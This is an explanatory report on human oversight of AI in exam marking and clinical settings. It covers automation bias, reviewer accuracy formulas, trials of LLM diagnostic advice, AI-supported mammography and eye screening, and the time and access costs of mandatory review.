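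Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, gave MPs two reasons for the ban: AI still makes mistakes, and its marks are hard to challenge (Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). In a July speech covered by FE Week, he added that it "hallucinates" and reflects biases. AI's mistakes need to be compared with those of human markers, and in Texas the engine did about as well as a second person on most answers. But Texas schoolchildren's essays are a poor guide to an A-level history paper, where an original argument can earn high marks and the grade may decide a university place. The difficulty of challenging marks matters less if a pupil can have a person re-mark her work, as in Texas, though she may still never learn why the software marked her down.

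The exam technology industry wants Ofqual to judge AI by whether it makes marking more accurate and consistent. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of answers and referred doubtful ones to people. That figure alone is not enough to judge the AI, because the level of agreement to expect depends on the type of question. Two people agree about 94% of the time on Texas's one-point questions, so 91% would be slightly low for those but remarkably high for essays.

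Ofqual's 2024 policy also has a gap, because it does not count computer marking as AI when human experts have set the marking rules in advance, and those rules can be wrong. In September 2026 Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils after experts reviewed short typed answers that did not fit the original marking rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The scoring engine had marked none of these answers, according to The Texas Tribune. About twice as many pupils gained from this review as from the rescores that districts and parents requested that year, so a buyer should ask for a human check on rule-based marking as well.

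The word "sole" does not define how much a person must do. An exam board could let AI propose every mark and pay examiners to confirm them quickly, like the doctor who signs 300 results an hour. Texas's markers score without seeing the engine's result, so their judgment is more independent, but they mark far fewer answers.

Bauckham accepts AI for quality assurance, such as detecting odd patterns in an examiner's marks, which suggests a better arrangement. A person and the software would each mark every answer separately, and a second person would read any answer on which the two differed widely. If that happened with one essay in ten, roughly the rate in Texas at a gap of two points, the second reads would cost about as much as a random 10% sample. They would go to the pupils most likely to have a wrong mark, and every pupil's essay would get some check. The board would still need a small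 random sample to find errors that the examiner and the software share. It would also have to pay examiners for every first mark, an expense Texas bought its engine to avoid.

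## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Human review can raise or lower accuracy, because a reviewer who corrects some of the AI's errors will usually also change some of its correct answers. Researchers have measured both effects in medicine, using cases where they already knew the right diagnosis.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is then:

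*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer repairs more outputs than she spoils. For that, *d*/*f* has to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a retinal grader corrects 40% of the software's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct grades. If the software is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 errors and wrongly changes 40 correct grades, so accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84. If the software is right in 900 cases, she corrects 40 errors and wrongly changes 45 correct grades, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.895. The table extends the example to other levels of software accuracy.

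| Accuracy of the AI alone | *d*/*f* needed for review to help | Accuracy after this grader's review (*d*/*f* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.45% |

Better AI therefore makes useful review harder, even if the reviewer is as careful as before, because she has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs that she might wrongly change. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtle, so *d* may fall as the AI improves.

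Automation bias reduces both how often clinicians correct the software's errors (*d*) and how often they change its correct results to wrong ones (*f*). If a doctor approves every result, accuracy is the same as with the software alone. Her patients are no worse off, but they may believe that somebody has checked their results, and the hospital has paid for her time.

The formula compares AI reviewed by a clinician with AI working alone. If a clinician would otherwise do the whole job herself, the hospital should also compare her performance with and without AI.

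Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although some errors harm patients more than others. At 90% accuracy, the grader corrects 40 grades and makes 45 correct ones wrong, which lowers accuracy by half a point. Many patients would consider this a good trade if the 40 were missed cases of retinopathy and the 45 were healthy eyes that she referred to a specialist. But if the 40 were false alarms and the 45 were diseased eyes that she cleared, the review did serious harm.

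In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) model a radiologist's decision by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. She should act on a suspected disease when its odds exceed the first harm divided by the second. If a miss is ten times as bad, she should act whenever the probability of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A careful radiologist who follows this rule will raise many false alarms, so she will look bad if judged by a simple count of right answers.

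False alarms can be dangerous too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians caught three in four of these errors, a high value of *d* compared with most of the experiments below. Even so, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

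### Experiments with earlier AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its evidence is now dated. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

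Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, so review could improve on the AI alone only if *d*/*f* was above 2.7. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

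This is a useful hypothesis for a hospital, though the participants in the 106 experiments included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. The gap also appeared only in decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list. When the task was to create something, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but that gain could have been due to chance.

In a realistic test, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely and asked them to assess chest X-rays with the image alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the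 radiologists.

The average conceals that the AI's predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the software both misread a faint shadow, she counts it as evidence twice and becomes too sure of her diagnosis.

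The algorithm dates from 2019, and newer software may do better. The finding about clinical history is more likely to last, because it concerns information that the reviewer has and the software lacks. Unlike a retinal grader, a doctor checking an AI scribe's note has such information.

Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated automation bias in a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, those with moderate experience about 25%, and the most experienced about 46%.

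For the most experienced group, *d*/*f* is about 2.6, so their review would improve results only if the AI was right less than about 72% of the time. For the least experienced, the limit is about 50%. These limits are rough because the experiment required an exact category on a scale where neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such evidence as a signal that needs confirmation because it comes from simulated reading. But the size of the fall makes it risky to rely on a consultant's experience alone for protection.

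### Wrong advice from language models

Language models pose a different problem for reviewers because a chatbot can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a registered randomized trial in Pakistan, tested whether trained doctors would be misled. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

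*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. Doctors with sound advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the doctors with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases with errors.

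Trained doctors caught many of the errors, but far from all, which supports testing graders at the end of their training, as the retinal contract does. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use a chatbot that cites its sources. They built the chatbot, CORA, to search dermatology guidelines and textbooks before answering. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

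The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This is good evidence that CORA helped them, although some of the gain may have come from simply thinking again.

The physicians' final answers were less accurate than CORA's own. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Where CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, so *d* was 34%. Where it was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644, so *f* was 10%. The ratio *d*/*f* was therefore about 3.2, but with an AI as accurate as CORA it must be at least 7 to keep review from lowering accuracy. If the physicians had been reviewing CORA's answers for release to patients, their review would have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

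This calculation makes CORA look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers used only questions for which it had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set, and because exam questions leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person. But CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model far from the strongest available. With GPT-5 in the same system, accuracy on the benchmark questions reached 93%, and a reviewer would then need a *d*/*f* of about 13.

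Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so harder questions could explain part of the difference. Still, a passage about the right disease can seem to support a claim it doesn't make. Buyers who ask for source links, as doctors might in an AI scribe, should test whether the links help users reject false statements.

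Other trials with language models also found that doctors do not reliably add to the model's accuracy. In a trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A later trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that GPT-4 helped doctors make better decisions about managing patients but slowed them down, and that doctors with the model did not clearly do better than the model alone.

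All of these trials used written cases. The task was more like reading a referral letter than seeing a patient, when a doctor can examine them, ask another question or order a test.

### Why automation bias varies

Some recent experiments found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the software displayed a wrong answer in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer, and only 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

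That is reassuring about pathologists who use this AI as an aid, but it does not show that their review would make the AI's answers more accurate. When software is right 97.7% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer's *d*/*f* is above 43. A pathologist who corrected 90% of the software's errors would have to spoil no more than about 2% of its correct answers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result from another pathology experiment, in which experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They were right to change it in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so they gave up a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. For the doctor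 with twelve seconds per result, this suggests that haste may affect the size of her mistakes as well as their number.

Experiments like these last hours or days, but a hospital may use the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

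The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality did not change, which counts against a large increase in serious mistakes, but deaths are a crude measure of missed or falsely diagnosed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so patients in the same hospital system got quite different kinds of review under the same arrangement.

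Researchers running a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments checked whether doctors copied its conclusions. They compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help and could barely tell the two sets apart. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* presents this as strong evidence against direct copying, and it is, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot's report.

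### When AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement by having AI check clinicians' work. Clinical officers, who have three years' training and a supervised internship, examine the patient and make the decisions. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes in the background and warns of possible mistakes. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell signals optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing but can reject it.

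The same formula applies when the AI checks the clinician. Here *a* is the clinician's accuracy, *d* is the share of her errors that the AI leads her to correct, and *f* is the share of her right decisions that it leads her to change to wrong ones. If she is right 70% of the time, the check helps whenever *d*/*f* is above 2.3. An AI checker can therefore be useful without being especially good, as long as clinicians make many mistakes and heed its advice.

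*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes in advance. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o, so independent confirmation was important.

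*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also compatible with no effect or a slight increase.

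Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But better notes may not have changed outcomes for most patients, many of whom had ordinary infections that would have cleared up anyway. Epocrates reports that the trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, which would take more than 100,000 patients.

A panel of experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, the main problem must have been that clinicians neglected good advice.

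Penda's alerts nevertheless have an advantage over ordinary human review, because the AI checks every note without fatigue and clinicians need to reconsider only the cases it flags. The results may not carry over to countries where clinicians already make fewer errors. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a similar caution about richer health systems.

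### Loss of skill

A mandate for human review assumes that the reviewer could do the task without the AI. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland gives some reason to doubt that reviewers will keep that ability. Researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four centres, some before and some after the centres introduced AI that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, as Sánchez also reports.

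If the AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 when they worked without it. But the study was not randomized, so the patients may have been different in the later months, or the doctors busier. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study.

The doctors' loss of skill also has to be weighed against the additional adenomas found with AI. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has working AI may therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors' skill declines. The decline becomes dangerous when the software fails, or when the hospital relies on those doctors to notice what the software has missed.

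A doctor who must approve every AI output may still lose skill, because approving an answer is different practice from finding one. A hospital could reserve a random share of cases for doctors to do without AI. This would keep them in practice and let the hospital see whether their performance was slipping. Patients in those cases might lose some of the AI's benefit, so the hospital would need to draw them from low-risk cases or have the AI check the doctor's result afterwards.

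### What improves review

The most intuitive improvement is to have clinicians judge the case before they see the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* summarises the best direct evidence, a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors used AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

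The physicians in Chanda's study also answered before they saw CORA's answer, and many of them still switched from a right answer to a wrong one that had a convincing citation. Answering first may also have made some of them stubborn. In 61 of the 67 decisions they got wrong when CORA was right, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. Judging first is probably most useful for measurement, because the hospital gets a record of what the clinician thought before the AI could influence her. But it saves her little time, because she has to do the full work on every case.

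Evidence is mixed on whether showing the AI's uncertainty helps. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from displaying the AI's confidence or explaining its answers. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. Radiologists in Agarwal's study saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when the AI was uncertain.

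A 2026 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was more encouraging. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models, each from a different family. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

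The errors in the study were probably easier to detect than those in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted them by hand and the other models could probably recognise many of them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would stay green. A hospital should test such a warning on the product's real errors before letting clinicians rely on it.

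Routing only selected cases to a clinician has the best theoretical support. Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its confidence scores mark 200 cases as doubtful, including 60 of its 100 errors. A grader who corrects 40% of the errors she sees (*d*) and makes 5% of the correct grades wrong (*f*) reviews only those 200. She corrects 24 errors and makes 7 correct grades wrong, so accuracy rises to 91.7%. If she reviewed all 1,000, it would fall to 89.5%. Selective review helps because the software is right in only 70% of the cases she sees, compared with 90% overall.

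Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They calculated how best to divide the X-rays, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time, and found that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless training could correct the way radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment. This is a simulation based on experimental results, not a trial of routing in a hospital. Direct tests are rare. Only 3 of the experiments in Vaccaro's survey divided the work in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

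Routing depends on the software flagging the cases where it is uncertain. In the example, nobody reviews the 40 errors among the cases it did not flag, so the hospital still needs to check a random sample of those cases. A contract that requires a clinician to approve every output rules out routing, even where routing would be cheaper and more accurate.

There is a good reason to give clinicians feedback on planted errors, but the evidence that it helps is only indirect. Clinicians often find out months later, or never, whether they were right to overrule the AI. With a planted error, the hospital can tell them the same day. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's survey and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

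When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though that gain was uncertain. Explanations may help only after people have had a chance to learn when the explanations are misleading. But none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

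Planted errors could also make a grader too suspicious. If she hears only about the errors she missed, she may start rejecting correct grades. At 90% accuracy, raising her *d* from 40% to 60% would mean she corrected 20 more errors per 1,000 cases, but if her *f* also rose from 5% to 8%, she would spoil 27 more correct grades. The hospital should therefore also give her feedback on cases where the software was right, including difficult ones, and tell her how often she changed a correct grade.

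## What review costs in time and access

In an invented example, a hospital's software produces 12,000 results a month, and a clinician must spend two minutes reviewing each one before the patient hears anything. The reviews take 400 hours a month. If the hospital's clinicians can spare only 300, they clear 9,000 results and the backlog grows by 3,000 a month. After six months, 18,000 results are waiting, and a patient examined then will wait about two months for a review.

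With 400 hours available, the same rule would cause hardly any delay. A review requirement delays patients little until the reviews need more hours than clinicians have, and after that the wait keeps growing. The hospital could stop the growth by finding another 100 hours a month, reviewing only three-quarters of the results, or cutting each review to a minute and a half. Managers may well prefer shorter reviews because they require no extra money or permission, but patients then get a less careful review instead of a longer wait.

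Several screening programmes have changed how much of the work people do, and their results give some idea of what those hours buy.

### One radiologist instead of two

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, or if both find something suspicious, they usually discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

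*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Every examination still had a human reader, with one radiologist for scores of 1 to 9 (about 92% of the total) and two for a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the software's marks on the image only at the end of their own reading.

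Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262) and raised only seven more false alarms (772 against 765).

These counts do not show how many cancers the screening missed, so the researchers also followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. The trial's final results, published in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase, and it narrowly did.

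Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers, 82 with AI support compared with 93 without it. The count is accurate, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5% compared with 73.8%.

For most women in MASAI, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and AI software gave that radiologist a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The trial supports replacing the second radiologist with this software. It doesn't show that a second radiologist adds nothing, and it didn't test screening without any radiologist.

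The trial's software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the remaining radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If the programme had recalled all 655 automatically, it would have called back about 400 women in addition to the 1,110 it did recall.

Denmark's Capital Region made a similar change in routine breast screening. From November 2021, one senior radiologist read the examinations that software scored as probably normal, and two read the rest with the software's help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. After the change, radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings than double reading would have required. The share of women recalled fell from 3.09%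 to 2.46%, while the share found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and here the median time since the last screening rose from 845 days before the change to 993 days after it. Tumours in the second group had about five more months to grow, so radiologists would probably have found more of them even without software. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, partly answers this concern in a set of slides, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), which reports that detection also rose among women with similar gaps between screenings. For those last screened about two and a half years earlier, it rose from 0.64% to 0.96%.

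The Danish researchers followed women for at least 180 days, which is too short to judge missed cancers, according to an editorial quoted in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. A larger before-and-after study by Lauritzen and others covers 270,974 women and counts interval cancers. Interval cancers made up 30.3% of all cancers before AI and 26.7% afterwards, while the number of readings fell by 36%. The drop in interval cancers' share was only just statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the MASAI result.

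British results are similar, though they depend on how a site uses the software. The GEMINI study tested several arrangements, and the main one found 10.4% more cancers without recalling more women (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). It could have reduced the workload by up to 31%. A site short of radiologists could choose an arrangement that saves more work, while another might prefer one with fewer recalls.

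### Software added to two radiologists

The German PRAIM study kept both readers, although it is sometimes grouped with these results. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed more than 460,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the software. The software tagged examinations as normal if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again.

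After adjustment for differences between the groups, pairs of radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the software, compared with 5.7 when neither did. The pairs that used it also recalled slightly fewer women. The software's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses that both radiologists might otherwise have missed. This is good evidence for adding software to double reading, but it does not justify dropping one of the radiologists.

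In PRAIM, radiologists using the software typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on one with a warning. The second readings that MASAI removed were mostly of low-risk examinations, which are probably quicker to read, so the Swedish radiologists' hours may have fallen by less than 44%.

The AI group in MASAI needed 48,444 fewer readings. That would save roughly 525 hours at 39 seconds per reading, the German average for examinations tagged as normal, or 807 hours at a full minute. The AI group also had 83 more recalls. If each takes a radiologist an hour, the net saving is roughly 440 to 720 hours for 53,000 women, which would more than cover the invented hospital's shortfall for four months.

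### Removing the last reader

The programmes in Sweden and Denmark still had one radiologist read even the least suspicious images. The German and Danish figures include the cancers that radiologists found in examinations the software rated low-risk, so they can be used to estimate what radiologists contribute in those cases.

| | Germany, AI group | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the software rated low-risk | 154,891 | 53,438 |
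| Radiologists who read each one | Two | One |
| Women recalled from this group | 1,905 | 215 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 14 |
| Examinations per cancer found | 7,745 | 3,817 |
| Women recalled per cancer found | 95 | 15 |

If each reading took a minute, the Danish radiologists spent about 64 hours on low-risk images for each cancer they found. Before the region introduced AI, two radiologists read every image, which took about 290 readings per cancer, or less than five hours. Reading low-risk images is therefore a very slow way to find cancer, although that matters little to the women whose cancers were among the 14 found this way.

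The better argument for keeping the Danish reader is that the radiologists could compare the new images with earlier ones and the software could not. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous examination. A version of the software that used earlier images might find some of these cancers, which would weaken the case for a human reader.

In Germany, reading the examinations tagged as normal also caused unnecessary worry. Radiologists recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer in order to find 20 who did. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under ordinary double reading, and the programme would have recalled 15% fewer women. They call this scenario "fictitious" because radiologists did read the examinations.

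The 20 cancers may also understate how many an attentive radiologist could find. In the German comparison group, where neither radiologist submitted a report with the software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 where at least one radiologist used the software. Automation bias could explain the difference, since a radiologist who sees "normal" before opening the images may look less carefully. But there were few cancers in either group, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so the groups may not be comparable.

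In a simulation that Vejborg describes, software alone assessed 114,421 Danish examinations from 2014 and 2015. When the researchers set it to find as many cancers as experienced radiologists had, it raised 5,825 false alarms, compared with 2,107 under double reading. Using software alone would have saved radiologists all 228,842 readings. Vejborg estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much of a radiologist's time as 30 to 50 readings. The 3,718 extra false alarms would therefore have used up between half and four-fifths of the time saved, and sent thousands more healthy women for further tests.

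The same group got better results when it removed readers selectively. In its main simulation, software alone handled the lowest-risk examinations, two radiologists read most of the others, and women with extremely high scores were to be recalled automatically. This arrangement found nearly as many cancers (69.7%, against 70.8%) with about a quarter fewer false alarms. The software is now several versions old, so newer products may do better in either arrangement.

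A prospective trial has since tested whether software can safely handle low-risk examinations without a human reader. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial covered 31,301 women and reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It compared this arrangement with the usual one on the same women, so each presumably had the usual human reading as well. That protects the participants, but it means the trial cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew that nobody was checking the examinations left to the software.

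### Eye screening in Scotland and England

Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme already lets software clear some patients without any person grading their images. In England, a person still grades every set.

Suppose a programme photographs 10,000 patients, and 3,000 sets of photographs are unreadable or show some disease. Under the English rules, the first grader reads all 10,000 sets, and a second reads the 3,000 plus a random 10% of the other 7,000. That makes 13,700 readings, not counting any needed to settle disagreements. If software replaced the first grader, as in the 2024 English proposal, people would make 3,700 readings. Without the random check, they would make 3,000.

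The random check adds only 700 readings, or about 12 hours at a minute each, and it is the only part of this arrangement that would reveal disease in eyes the software had cleared. The larger uncertainty is how many healthy eyes the software flags. If it sent 4,000 sets to graders instead of 3,000, they would make 4,600 readings, still about a third of the present number.

Software that works alone, such as IDx-DR, could affect access more than either of these arrangements. A patient could have her eyes photographed at an ordinary diabetes appointment and learn the result before going home. Seeing an eye specialist instead requires another appointment and perhaps another day off work, and some patients will never go.

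But this benefit comes partly from where the examination takes place. A diabetes clinic could also photograph a patient's eyes on the spot and send the images to a human grader. She would wait for the result but would not have to travel. Comparing an immediate software result with a referral to an eye clinic therefore measures the combined effect of removing the appointment and the human grader. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group whose photographs are taken at the diabetes clinic and graded by people. If that group did nearly as well as the software group, a country with enough graders could keep human review and still reach most of the patients. Where graders are scarce, software may be the only realistic option, provided the clinic can afford it at the price insurers pay.

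An immediate result also helps only if treatment is available. Patients the software refers still have to see an eye specialist. If a programme screens twice as many people without hiring more specialists, the wait may shift from screening to treatment.

### Delays with other causes

Fewer readings may not shorten waits, because reading is often a small part of radiologists' work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. Reading screening mammograms took 9% of radiologists' time, so replacing one of the two readers with software would save 4.5%, or about 3.3 full-time radiologists nationwide. The share of time spent reading ranged from 5% to 21% across centres, so some would save much more than others.

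More recalls could cancel out the time saved. Norwegian programmes recall 3.2% of women, and each recall takes a radiologist about an hour. On these figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose to about 4.9%. The recall rate rose much less than that in MASAI and fell in Denmark, so a net saving seems likely. But the software probably won't solve a hospital's staff shortage.

The Danish programme cut readings by a third with the software, but the women it screened afterwards had gone almost five months longer since their last examination than women screened before. Much of that delay must have built up before the software arrived, so it does not show that the software failed. Still, a shorter reading queue does not create more appointments, because software that reads images does not reduce radiographers' work. According to Vejborg's slides, the examination takes six to ten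 minutes of a radiographer's time, while each reading takes one to three minutes.

She adds that the reading times apply "when the systems are working". Poor software can waste a reviewer's time even when the review is quick. In PRAIM, notes made in the new viewer did not display properly in the older ones, which made consensus meetings awkward. The new viewer also couldn't enlarge all four images together until the company added that feature during the study. Some radiologists therefore read the examinations tagged as normal in the new viewer, then switched to the old one for the rest. A hospital in this position may conclude that human review is slow when the delay comes from using two programs that don't work together.

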